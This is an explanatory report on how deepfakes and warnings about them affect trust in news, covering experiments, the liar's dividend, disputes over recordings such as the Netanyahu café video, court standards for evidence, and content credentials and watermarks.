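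When the researchers calculated c for each person, the three groups did not differ reliably, so the shift toward doubt is modest at most. The study's design explains the very low d′. The researchers had tested 19 items beforehand and picked eight that would avoid near-unanimous answers, so the low score does not show that Canadians can hardly tell true news from false.

Most people who had seen the Putin video wrote that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore," but their ratings had moved by only a few points. An interviewer who asked only for such reactions would have reported a collapse of trust.

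### Fact-checks and lessons

The usual remedies against misinformation also cause some doubt about true material. In the autumn of 2022, researchers tested fact-checks, tips for reading the news critically and news coverage about misinformation on about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw these as posts on a mock Facebook page. The researchers tested each remedy in its usual form and in a form reworked to cause less needless doubt. Afterwards everyone rated three true claims and two false ones on a four-point scale.

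In the United States, fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by 0.35 to 0.37 points, but four of the six kinds of post reduced belief in the true claims by 0.10 to 0.13 points. In Poland, four of the six reduced belief in the true claims by 0.13 to 0.16 points, and only the fact-checks reduced belief in the false ones. There were no clear effects in Hong Kong. The reworked versions did no better than the originals, although more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed what the posts emphasized.

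Only the American fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false claims. In Poland, coverage that stressed the dangers of misinformation without mentioning its rarity narrowed the gap. It isn't surprising that fact-checks did best, since they tell readers that a particular claim is false and why, while general warnings don't help them tell true claims from false ones.

Teaching people to spot fakes might work better than alarming them. In an experiment that a researcher described in the Conway Daily Sun, written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues cite research in which some kinds of training helped people tell deepfakes from real videos, though how much depended on the viewer's digital literacy and partisanship and on the deepfake itself. Practice alone seems to do little. In a 2021 experiment they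 cite, people got no better over ten attempts.

### When the fakes themselves multiply

*Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) reports two online experiments that exposed people to a small flood of false headlines rather than only warning them about one. The 2,735 American participants rated about 18 headlines each. The experiments varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83%, or from roughly 3 headlines to 15.

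In a study by Altay and colleagues, people who saw more false headlines came away with less trust in the news. They did not rate the headlines any differently and were no better or worse at telling true from false, but they became more overconfident in their ability to do so. The title of a 2023 draft mentioned increased skepticism in news judgment. The published title mentions overconfidence instead, so the effect on skepticism may not have been robust.

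Seeing mostly false headlines did not make people reject the true ones, but readers with calibrated trust would have become more skeptical as the share of false headlines rose. A reader with a d′ of 1.10 who knew that share and wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would believe almost everything when 3 of 18 headlines were false, including about 98% of the true ones. When 15 of 18 were false, the same reader would believe only about 18% of the true ones. The real participants, who had to work out the share for themselves, lowered their opinion of the news in general but judged each headline as before.

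The 2022 experiments on remedies found the reverse. People's ratings of individual claims fell, while their trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions mostly did not change. Trust surveys are therefore poor evidence of whether people have started to disbelieve true stories, but people who make the collapse argument often infer that disbelief from a fall in trust.

An early deepfake experiment, published in 2020, found that the video caused more doubt than deception. Researchers showed 2,005 British adults one of three cuts of a well-known fake in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump a "dipshit." Two cuts left out the ending, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is doing the voice. When asked whether Obama had ever said this, about 15% to 17% of each group said yes. But 35% to 37% of those who had not seen the ending said they didn't know, compared with 27.5%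 of those who had.

The uncertain viewers also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-step scale, even after adjusting for how much they had trusted it before. But the deepfake made only about 8.5 more people in 100 uncertain, which implies an average drop in trust of only about 0.015 points (0.085 × 0.175). The question was also only about social media, where some extra doubt may be a good thing. And a few viewers may have said "I don't know" because nobody can know what Obama says in private.

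More recent work suggests that viewers rely on how a video looks when judging its credibility. For *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues ran three experiments in 2023 in which Americans watched an educational video about viruses. In one, some of the 365 participants saw a version with the same script but a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Flaws in the deepfakes made people rate the message as less credible, as did a ghosting effect in the other two experiments, which involved no AI. What people learned from the video hardly changed.

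Viewers who rely on visible flaws to decide whether to trust a video will accept a polished fake. They will doubt an accurate lecture with a clumsy synthetic presenter, and probably also a genuine phone video with bad compression. Looking for flaws may still have been useful in 2023, when synthetic video often had them, but it becomes less reliable as the tools improve.

### Doubt that stays in one place

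In some experiments, doubt was selective, as the restoration argument requires. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* combines an analysis of news coverage with two experiments. Most coverage of misinformation explicitly blames social media, and reading it lowered people's trust in news on social media but raised their trust in print news. The Süddeutsche Zeitung quiz, by contrast, lowered trust in all sources, including slightly in the newspaper itself.

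The difference is probably because readers of the coverage learned where the problem was, while people who took the quiz learned only that fakes are hard to spot. Blaming social media is also roughly accurate, given how many misleading posts Science Feedback found on TikTok. But newspapers have an interest in blaming social media, and readers might believe them whether or not the blame was fair. The same method could work for a partisan channel that blames the mainstream press.

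People can also doubt individual items on a site. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, ran three experiments in which people judged how trustworthy Airbnb hosts were from their written profiles. Participants who thought AI had written all the profiles did not trust the hosts less for it. When participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing, they mistrusted the hosts whose profiles were labelled as AI-written or looked AI-written to them. Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

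The web now mixes human and synthetic content. The Replicant Effect implies that suspicion should be strong now and fade if nearly everything becomes synthetic. That is a problem for the restoration argument, in which people value human work more as synthetic content spreads. They might instead stop caring who wrote what. However, an Airbnb profile is tied to a real apartment, so guests can worry less about its wording. Readers of a news report usually have no such way to check it.

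Selective doubt also works less well when fakes copy people viewers already know. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026), participants judged celebrity videos in a laboratory. They were right about 80% of the time, but they accepted 27% of the manipulated clips as real, and 32% when they knew the face well. They identified human look-alikes 95% of the time.

So the people whose word viewers rely on most may be the easiest to fake. The clips came largely from a public collection of deepfakes. Today's best tools may make more convincing ones, which would presumably raise the 32%. But people watching at home usually have more context than a silent clip in a laboratory provides.

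### Suspicion of human work

The Replicant Effect directs doubt at the right items only if people can tell which ones AI wrote, and mostly they can't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) reviews the evidence. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people judged AI-written personal profiles correctly 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In other research, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. With poetry, people did slightly worse than chance and preferred the rhythm of the AI's poems. However, people who use AI tools for writing every day recognize AI-written nonfiction with high accuracy.

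Readers who judge authorship with 52% accuracy can wrongly suspect many human writers. Suppose they suspect 50% of AI-written texts and 46% of human ones. If half of all texts are AI-written, 48% of the suspected texts are human work. If only 10% are AI-written, as in Pew's sample of the web, 89% of the suspected texts are human work. If readers became slower to accuse but no better at telling the two apart, they would accuse fewer people, but most of the accused would still be innocent.

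Police have already wrongly suspected a video of being fake. In a case that made the news in 2021, officers in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high school cheerleaders vaping, to get them thrown off their squad. Ternovski and colleagues report that forensic experts found no evidence of manipulation, and that the arresting officer admitted relying on the "naked eye." The police seem to have made an honest mistake, which they could hardly have made before deepfakes existed. The next section covers people who cry fake to escape blame.

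Mistaking a person's work for AI output harms the maker even without a police case. In one experiment that Dibia cites, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the researchers presented them as AI-generated. People would presumably also give lower ratings to a human painter's work if they suspected it was AI-generated.

Dibia's own data show how often buyers make this accusation unprompted. Between 28 February and 7 March 2026, Dibia collected Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight categories and had an AI model score each one for whether the reviewer suspected AI authorship. A second model's scores agreed almost perfectly with the first's on a sample of the reviews. Of the 863 reviews with one to three stars, 4.4% contained the accusation. The rate was highest for books about generative AI, at 35% (13 of 37 reviews). Gardening came second at 5.7%,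 and every category had some.

Some of the suspicion looks well founded. For a few books, mainly self-published ones on generative AI, several reviewers independently cited evidence such as an author who did not seem to exist or text full of chatbot answers. In other reviews, "AI-generated" was just an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Complaints about thin content and poor presentation were much more common in reviews that alleged AI use than in other critical reviews.

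Reviewers who accused a book of being written by AI cited evidence of how it was made less often where suspicion was highest, among books about AI. Of the accusing reviews Dibia examined, three of 20 for those books cited such evidence, compared with four of nine in the nontechnical categories. Readers of AI books may be more practiced at recognizing a chatbot's style, or the subject may have made them think of AI authorship. Dibia can't tell which, because nobody knows how many of the books AI wrote.

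The 4.4% figure suggests restraint more than general cynicism. These reviewers were dissatisfied customers, probably the people most inclined to make the accusation, yet more than 95% of them complained about something else.

### How long the doubt lasts

Most of these results are attitudes that people reported within a single session. The Canadian experiment took participants about eight minutes, and the experiments with the virus video took between four and 17. When researchers followed up later, the effects had usually shrunk. In the 2022 experiments on remedies, the American participants answered a second survey after a week, and every effect had disappeared, including both the reduced belief in true claims and the benefit of the fact-checks.

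Seeing a fake more than once may not change this much. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which some people watched a deepfake of a politician twice. Among the American participants, who saw one of Nancy Pelosi, the second viewing did further damage to her reputation but did not make the fabricated claims more believable. Most of the effects had faded by the end of the week. Two viewings are far fewer than a flood would bring, and feelings about a politician differ from willingness to believe the next real video.

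Short-lived effects can add up if something keeps renewing them. Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular American news sites in March 2021 and got 11,700 results for deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat" or "danger." Someone who hears a new warning every few days may never return to their earlier level of trust. *Echoes of Doubt* suggests that this is already happening, because even participants who saw no video leaned slightly toward calling news fake, though that lean was within the margin of error.

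Evidence from outside the laboratory covers longer periods but is harder to interpret. *Misinformation in action* combines repeated surveys of the same people with records of what they did online. People who encountered more fake news trusted mainstream media less, whatever their party. Moderates and conservatives who encountered more of it also had more confidence in political institutions, so they had not lost trust in everything. But people who already disliked the mainstream press may have been more likely to visit fake news sites.

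The Amazon reviews show real behavior, though each is a single act by an unhappy buyer. The drop in cancellations at Süddeutsche Zeitung is still the best evidence of lasting behavior, but that experiment did not measure how readers judged true and false stories.

Doubt could also do lasting damage by driving people away from the news. Earlier research had found that using the news makes people more aware of both true and false stories and less likely to believe the false ones. *News Informs and Boosts Discernment* (2025) reports a replication of this finding, based on two surveys of the same 3,395 people in France and Germany. If the finding is right, cynics who give up the news also lose practice at telling true stories from false ones. They could end up worse at spotting fakes than before they began to doubt, long after the warning that caused the doubt has worn off.

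## The liar's dividend: dismissing real evidence as fake

People embarrassed by a genuine recording benefit when others doubt it. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. The denial relies only on the audience knowing that fakes are possible, so the liar doesn't have to make a fake or even point to one.

Politicians were dismissing evidence as fake before good deepfakes existed. In 2017 Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days." *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) uses this remark to illustrate informational uncertainty, in which the politician persuades people that nobody can know what is true. It contrasts this with oppositional rallying, in which the politician blames enemies for the story and so gives supporters a reason to stay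 loyal. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, did this when tapes came out of him insulting women and Black people. He said opponents were releasing "phony" tapes to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that the tapes were real.

### What cheap fakes do to a recording

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain minister takes bribes. If the minister does, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will surface. If the minister doesn't, a convincing video can only come from a forger, and while forgery is hard the chance of that is 0.5%. Then a video appears. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the new chance that the minister takes bribes:

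(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.005) ≈ 0.98

The top of the fraction is the chance that the minister is corrupt and a video exists. The bottom adds the chance that the minister is honest and a video exists anyway. Now suppose that forgery becomes cheap, and the chance of a convincing fake rises from 0.5% to 10%:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.68

The video is the same and may be perfectly genuine, but it now leaves about a one-in-three chance that the minister is innocent.

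The likelihood ratio has fallen from 100 when forgery was hard (0.5 divided by 0.005) to 5 now that forgery is easy. This ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Other evidence can make up the difference if it is independent of the video. A bank record that is 20 times likelier to exist if the minister took the money would multiply the ratio back to 100 and return belief to 98%. A second clip from the same anonymous account adds almost nothing, because whoever forged one could have forged both.

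The effect also depends on what the viewer thought beforehand:

| Viewer's belief before the video | After the video, when fakes are rare | After the video, when fakes are cheap | After the video and independent corroboration, when fakes are cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter: 5% | 84% | 21% | 84% |
| Undecided: 30% | 98% | 68% | 98% |
| Opponent: 70% | 99.6% | 92% | 99.6% |

When fakes are rare, the video convinces nearly everyone, including most supporters. When fakes are common, the supporter and the opponent end up 71 points apart, even though both reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs. As fakes spread, recordings first lose their ability to settle arguments.

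A politician who calls a recording a deepfake provides hardly any evidence that it is one, since a guilty politician and an innocent one would both say so. But the denial can change how likely viewers think a forgery is. Talking about the general unreliability of video makes them more suspicious of all recordings, while naming an enemy with a motive makes them more suspicious of this one in particular. If forgery really has become that common, viewers are right to trust the recording less, and the liar benefits from a real loss of information. If it hasn't, the liar has misled them, and a fact-checker could correct the mistake.

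Looking harder at the video doesn't help much. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security Phase II* (2026), a Utah Valley University study, 58.7% of participants took synthetic videos for real. People who said they were extremely familiar with deepfakes did no better (41% correct) than those who said they were not familiar at all (42%). If a viewer accepts 80% of real videos and 58.7% of fake ones, the judgment "it looks real to me" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, compared with 20 for the bank record.

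Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021) that a video carries information about an event to the extent that it is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't. Deepfakes therefore reduce the information in all videos, including real ones. Regina Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) describes a wider loss. People learn most of what they know from what others tell them, and recordings act as a backstop to that testimony. Sometimes a recording corrects a false account directly, but more often the possibility of a recording makes people careful about what they say happened. Officials who could dismiss any tape would have less reason to be careful.

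Joshua Habgood-Coote replied in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) that people have manipulated photographs for as long as photography has existed, and that trust in recordings has always rested on social practices, such as newspapers sacking photographers who alter pictures. On this view, the 0.5% in the example was low because the people who handled recordings had rules and mostly followed them, not because of how cameras work. They could keep it low in the same way now.

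Habgood-Coote's reply works better for footage from a broadcaster that checks what it shows, because checking can keep the forgery rate low, as the restoration argument also predicts. It works less well for a clip from a stranger's phone, which no such institution has checked, and many of the recordings that embarrass powerful people begin as such clips.

### Experiments on false denials

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a true story in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some then saw no reply from the politician, while others read a false denial written by the researchers. One version of the denial appealed to uncertainty, arguing that "you can't know what's true these days," and another tried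 to rally supporters by blaming opponents who would say anything, according to Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

Two of the experiments, Study 1 in 2021 and Study 4 in 2022, told some participants about the remark in text and showed others the video. These are the gains in support compared with staying silent, in standard deviations:

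| Type of false denial | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| Rallying against opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear gain | 0.14 |

For text stories, politicians gain a fairly large amount of support from a false denial of a few sentences. In 2021, 44% of people who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a false denial. In 2022, the share was 58% without a denial and about 49% with one.

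Schiff and colleagues expected the rallying message to work mainly on the politician's own side. Its effect was larger there (0.28 standard deviations), but it also influenced people from the opposing party (0.17).

The evidence is less clear on whether people believed the denials. In the last experiment, 44% of participants who saw no reply believed that the politician had really made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. Earlier experiments, which asked about belief in vaguer terms, found no clear change. Some participants may simply have liked a politician who fought back.

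The denials helped the liar but did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Only 23% to 33% of participants trusted the media to begin with, so trust had little room to fall, and each person saw only one or two denials. Still, the result counts against a simple version of the collapse argument, in which every successful lie also makes the public more cynical about news in general.

The third experiment, with 2,996 people, compared a false claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference within the margin of error. False claims of misinformation may therefore work no better than the plain denials politicians used long before deepfakes, which weakens the case for blaming deepfakes for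 the dividend. But the experiment can't rule out that awareness of fakes has made plain denials more believable.

Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claim of misinformation than after the apology. Schiff and colleagues suggest this is because an apology confirms that the reporters were right.

Fact-checking may cancel the benefit a politician gets from dismissing real evidence as fake. In one experiment, the politician's gain vanished among people who read a statement rejecting the false claim. But the gain was only 0.08 standard deviations to start with, so the fact-check had little to remove.

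### Whether video still resists denial

Most denials failed against video, which is the most hopeful result in these experiments and also the one most likely to be out of date. Schiff and colleagues finished their fieldwork in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out and well before anyone could generate a realistic video from a sentence. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% in 2021 to 8% by late 2022. The one denial that worked against video came in the later experiment. But that experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and drew its participants from a different survey platform, so the denial may have worked for reasons unrelated to deepfakes.

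The comparison between text and video was also somewhat uneven. A politician accused in print only had to say the story was false, while one who appeared on video had to say someone had made a deepfake, which is a more elaborate and probably less plausible claim.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, also noticed that participants had found half of the videos somewhat familiar, which was a problem because people tend to believe what they have encountered before. So at the start of 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany real clips of American state politicians whom Germans were unlikely to know. In each clip the politician slurred words during a speech, and participants were asked to imagine finding it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

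Participants rated both politicians higher on a seven-point scale of leadership ability when they falsely called the video a deepfake than when they apologized. One scored 4.39 after the false claim and 2.97 after apologizing, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. The average difference, 1.22 points, is about one standard deviation. The false claim also made people more likely to think the video had been manipulated. As in the American experiments, it had no clear effect on trust in the media.

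This is good evidence that a false denial can work better than an apology, even when there is video. It is much weaker evidence that the denial itself helps, because nobody in the experiment saw a politician stay silent. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk at work, which would lower anyone's leadership score. The researchers' analysis supports this caution. Only about 0.2 points of the 1.22-point gap came through the belief that the video was fake, so roughly five-sixths of it came from something else.

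The choice of scandal may have helped the liars too. Anyone can make a speaker sound drunk by slowing down a clip, so slurred speech is easier to explain away than a clear sentence. Most participants were students, and none of them could vote for the politicians. The fieldwork is newer than the American experiments but predates the current video generators. Nobody seems to have compared silence, an apology and a false claim of AI as responses to video evidence, with participants who have spent a year or two scrolling past synthetic clips.

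### Four disputes over recordings

Real disputes differ from these experiments because the audience can respond, and journalists have days or weeks to check the evidence. On 16 July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol published a statement saying that AI had generated a leaked recording of him talking with two associates. They had discussed the 2018 revolution and leading politicians in ways that many Sudanese found offensive. Ardol argued that it had become easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. Investigators found that the recording was authentic.

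*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) analyzed 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's post. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of the denial and 1.9% expressed belief in it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce a recording with three speakers, overlapping voices and a satellite navigation device in the background. Others told Ardol to stand by the words or said that Ardol's character had been obvious for years.

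So the denial failed, at least among people who replied. They are not a sample of the Sudanese public, and a politician's critics are often the quickest to comment. Mohamed's comparison case also suggests the commenters weren't especially good at spotting fakes. When an Israeli presenter posted a recording that really was AI-generated, in which Sudan's army chief seemed to discuss occupying civilian homes, 82.1% of the replies expressed distrust of that post too. Only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. Most were about the presenter's motives or the political story, and some commenters believed the recording but defended what the general appeared to say. In both cases people mostly judged the person speaking to them. The technical argument about overlapping voices was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as voice generators improve.

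In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in court that a video of Elon Musk might be a deepfake, according to *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), an article on the Greek site Techblog. The company was being sued over a fatal crash in which the car's self-driving feature was on, and the plaintiffs wanted to use remarks Musk had made at a conference in 2016. The lawyers said Musk's fame made him a frequent target of deepfakes, but the video had been on YouTube for years. The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

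The argument backfired because a conference has organizers, an audience and its own copy of the recording, so there was plenty of independent evidence for the remarks. The judge could also ask Musk, who would have to answer under penalty of perjury. Voters watching a clip on their phones cannot compel an answer. Defendants had tried the excuse before. According to the *Liar's dividend* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who took a handgun to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, argued that evidence might be AI-generated. The jury convicted Reffitt anyway.

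In March 2026 the doubt came from the public. During the war between Iran and the US and Israel, rumors spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Tuquero (2026) reports in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. Netanyahu gave a press briefing on 12 March, and users shared a frame in which one hand seemed to have six fingers, a well-known flaw of older image generators. According to Mediaweek, the BBC pointed out that the apparent sixth finger was the bottom of the hand.

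Three days later Netanyahu posted a video from a café near Jerusalem, joking about the rumors and holding up both hands. Doubters replied that the coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. The café published photographs of the visit, and Reuters reported that it had also confirmed the visit with surveillance footage, according to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026). Fact-checkers matched the beams and shelves to older pictures of the café, and researchers found that the screen showed 2026. A detection company cofounded by Farid found no sign of AI in the video. The doubts continued, and on 17 March Netanyahu appeared in another video with the American ambassador, again counting fingers.

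Automated tools made things worse. Βλαχάκης reports that one detector rated the genuine café video "96.9% AI," and that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly labeled it synthetic. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM (2026) thought the video had backfired because Grok and the rumors had already prepared people to disbelieve it.

This case isn't quite a liar's dividend, because nobody was dodging blame for something on tape. Netanyahu was telling the truth and had trouble benefiting from it. Schiff and colleagues warn that people who need to rebut fakes may find no "truth-teller's dividend." In an earlier case in Gabon, a claim that a video of the president was a deepfake helped to set off a failed coup.

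Bayes' rule suggests why the corroboration did so little to persuade doubters. The photographs came from the café, and the ambassador represents Israel's closest ally. Someone who thought the Israeli government had faked the video would expect it to arrange these too, and so would hardly see them as independent evidence. The suspicion had some basis. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026) recalls that researchers at the University of Toronto lab had found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government. When a government makes fakes, people are more likely to suspect that its genuine videos are forged.

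Post counts don't show how many people believed the rumor, because they include jokes and rebuttals. Major news organizations treated the café video as genuine from the start. By October Netanyahu was commenting on riots in France as Israel's prime minister, which must have made any remaining rumor hard to sustain.

Those riots produced the most ambiguous case. On 21 October 2026, four days after some of the worst unrest in France for years, President Emmanuel Macron said that foreign politicians were exploiting the events and that AI-generated images showed things that had never happened. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter roundup of news agency reports, cites the Associated Press as reporting that Macron did not identify the images or explain how anyone had established that they were false.

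Macron was at least partly right. Le Monde described alleged AI images from the protests, including a demonstrator in a Pink Panther costume and an elderly couple supposedly stripped by the crowd. But the violence was real, and Reuters documented clashes and fires. Millions of people watched footage of protesters throwing stones at police vehicles. There is no evidence that Macron meant to dismiss the real footage, and nobody seems to have measured whether viewers believed it less afterwards.

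The problem is that the accusation is vague. If a president names a particular clip, journalists can check it, and the president faces consequences if the accusation is wrong. An accusation against unnamed images can't be disproved in the same way, and it casts a little more doubt on every clip from the riots, including those that show police misconduct or a failure to protect shops. Popular AI proposes that officials who call footage fake should name the clip, give a method that others can repeat, and correct themselves when they are mistaken. Reporters can start asking for this without any change in the law.

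### What courts ask for

Courts have long dealt with forged documents and doctored photographs. In American federal courts, whoever offers a recording must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, often through a witness who was there. The bar is low because the jury still decides how much to believe. In 2025 the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence held a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve without formally proposing it. It would require a party who called a recording an AI fabrication to present evidence of fabrication before the other side had to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic.

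Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, recommends something similar for the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. The court relies heavily on digital evidence, and in 2017 its judges issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander partly on the basis of videos from social media. They have yet to rule on an objection that a video is a deepfake. Dashti proposes three stages:

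1. The party offering the video shows where it came from and gives basic evidence that it is authentic.
2. The party objecting gives a concrete reason to suspect this video. "AI exists" is not enough, but a mismatch in the shadows or a gap in the file's history might be.
3. The judges order closer checks in proportion to how much the video matters and how serious the concern is.

The second stage is the difficult part, because the court's founding treaty forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. Dashti argues that the threshold respects this, since a defendant who gives a reason for doubt doesn't have to prove anything. The prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The proposal is one scholar's and is not binding, but it directly addresses the liar's dividend, because a bare denial would no longer be enough to force an expensive inquiry.

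Technical checks can answer only some of these questions. Investigators commonly record a file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the video since they collected it, but the video could have been a fake when someone first uploaded it. (A camera that signs its files as it records them would narrow this gap, which is a matter for the next section.)

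The Netanyahu case exposed a different weakness in detectors. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran five detection methods on 200 AI-generated images and 200 genuine photographs. Of the genuine photographs, 28% were flagged as AI by at least one method. Someone who wants to dismiss a real picture can therefore try several tools, with a better than one-in-four chance that one will label it AI. When Ali required two methods to agree, false alarms fell to 2%, while the share of AI images caught fell only from 98% to 91.5%. The likelihood ratio, as used in the bribery example, is 3.5 for an alarm from at least one method and about 46 when two agree.

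These figures probably overstate the detectors' accuracy. The genuine photographs were from 2014 or earlier and the AI images from April 2026, so the two sets may have differed in ways unrelated to whether AI made them. Real evidence also tends to reach a court after several rounds of compression and reposting, which can cause false alarms. But the principle that a court should ignore a single detector seems sound, and applying it would have meant disregarding the 96.9% result involving Netanyahu.

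### Who pays for corroboration

Corroboration restored belief to 98% in the bribery example, but someone has to find the bank record. Rebutting a one-sentence denial can take the original file, the phone that recorded it, platform records and an expert witness. Dashti points out that large institutions can handle this work more easily than defense teams, local journalists or witnesses. Alberto Fittarelli, a Citizen Lab researcher, said of the Netanyahu videos that verifying everything is "incredibly exhausting" and that not everyone has the means to do it.

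Independent material is also getting scarcer in some of the places that need it most. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarizes interviews with investigative journalists. A Financial Times reporter says there is much less open footage from Iran and Gaza than there was from Syria and Ukraine. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. The Guardian's head of visual forensics says investigations that once needed little more than a laptop and a phone may now need costly software.

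People can disagree about what happened even when there is plenty of genuine footage. After the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza in October 2023, news organizations studied the same bystander video and reached conflicting conclusions, and several later amended or qualified their reports. A commander who wants to dismiss a real video of an airstrike can now cite both the existence of deepfakes and the earlier mistakes of those who authenticate such videos.

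## Proving where content came from: credentials, watermarks and labels

An investigator's hash protects a video only after it has been collected. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft, wants the record to start earlier, inside the camera. Its standard underlies Content Credentials. If credentials worked everywhere, readers could look up a picture's origin instead of hunting for flaws in it.

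### One photograph, from camera to feed

Suppose a news agency's photographer photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera holds a private key, which is a secret number in a protected chip, and a certificate in which a recognized authority vouches for the matching public key. When the camera saves the picture, it writes a list that records the time, the camera model, the fact that the image came from a sensor and, if the photographer allows it, the location.

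The camera then calculates the image's hash and adds it to the list. Finally, it signs the list by combining it with the private key to produce a number that anyone can check with the public key but nobody can feasibly forge without the private key. The camera stores the list and the signature in the image file as its first credential.

At the agency, an editor crops the picture and brightens the sky. This changes the pixels, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard keeps the camera's credential as a record of the source and adds a second credential with a new hash, a list of the edits and its own signature. If the editor used a generative tool to add a stranded dog, the list would include that edit. The agency can add a credential in its own name when it publishes the picture.

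When the picture reaches a reader's feed, the app can recalculate the hash and check the signatures. It also looks up whether each certificate traces back to an authority on a list of trusted signers. This step matters because anyone can create a key and sign with it. The check has four possible results:

| Result | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| The hash matches and the signer is on the list | The file is as the signer left it, and the certificate identifies the signer |
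| The hash matches but the signer isn't on the list | The file is intact, but its origin is unknown |
| The hash doesn't match | Something changed the file without recording the change |
| There is no credential | Very little, for now |

A mismatch does not prove forgery, because a designer can cause one just as easily by resizing the picture in an old program.

### What a valid credential leaves open

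Valid credentials show which camera model took the picture, roughly when, and which edits the software recorded. They don't show that the scene is truthful. The photographer could have hired people to wade through a fountain, or left the dry street next door out of the frame. Someone could even photograph a sharp print of an AI-generated flood image, and the camera would correctly record that its sensor had captured an image. LeeYouk (2026) likewise notes in *Unspectacular Feed* that signed statements support provenance checks but don't establish factual accuracy.

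The system also depends on the companies that make the devices. In September 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure function to put a valid signature on an image that had never had one. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates.

Credentials can expose a false claim about where a file came from, and a newspaper can use them to show that a picture is its own. They don't show whether the newspaper's pictures give a fair account of an event, so readers still have to judge the newspaper itself.

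### Watermarks, and how marks get lost

A credential is data attached to an image, while a watermark is part of the image itself. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes too small for people to notice. AI companies also use simpler marks:

| Mark | What it can show | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain metadata tag | That a tool declared the file AI-made | Anyone can edit or delete it, and uploading often removes it |
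| Content Credential | Origin and edits, with a signature that exposes tampering | Uploads, screenshots and older software can drop it |
| Invisible watermark | That a particular company's tool made the content | Heavy alteration can weaken it, and only a matching detector can read it |
| Visible watermark | AI origin, at a glance | People crop it out or don't notice it |

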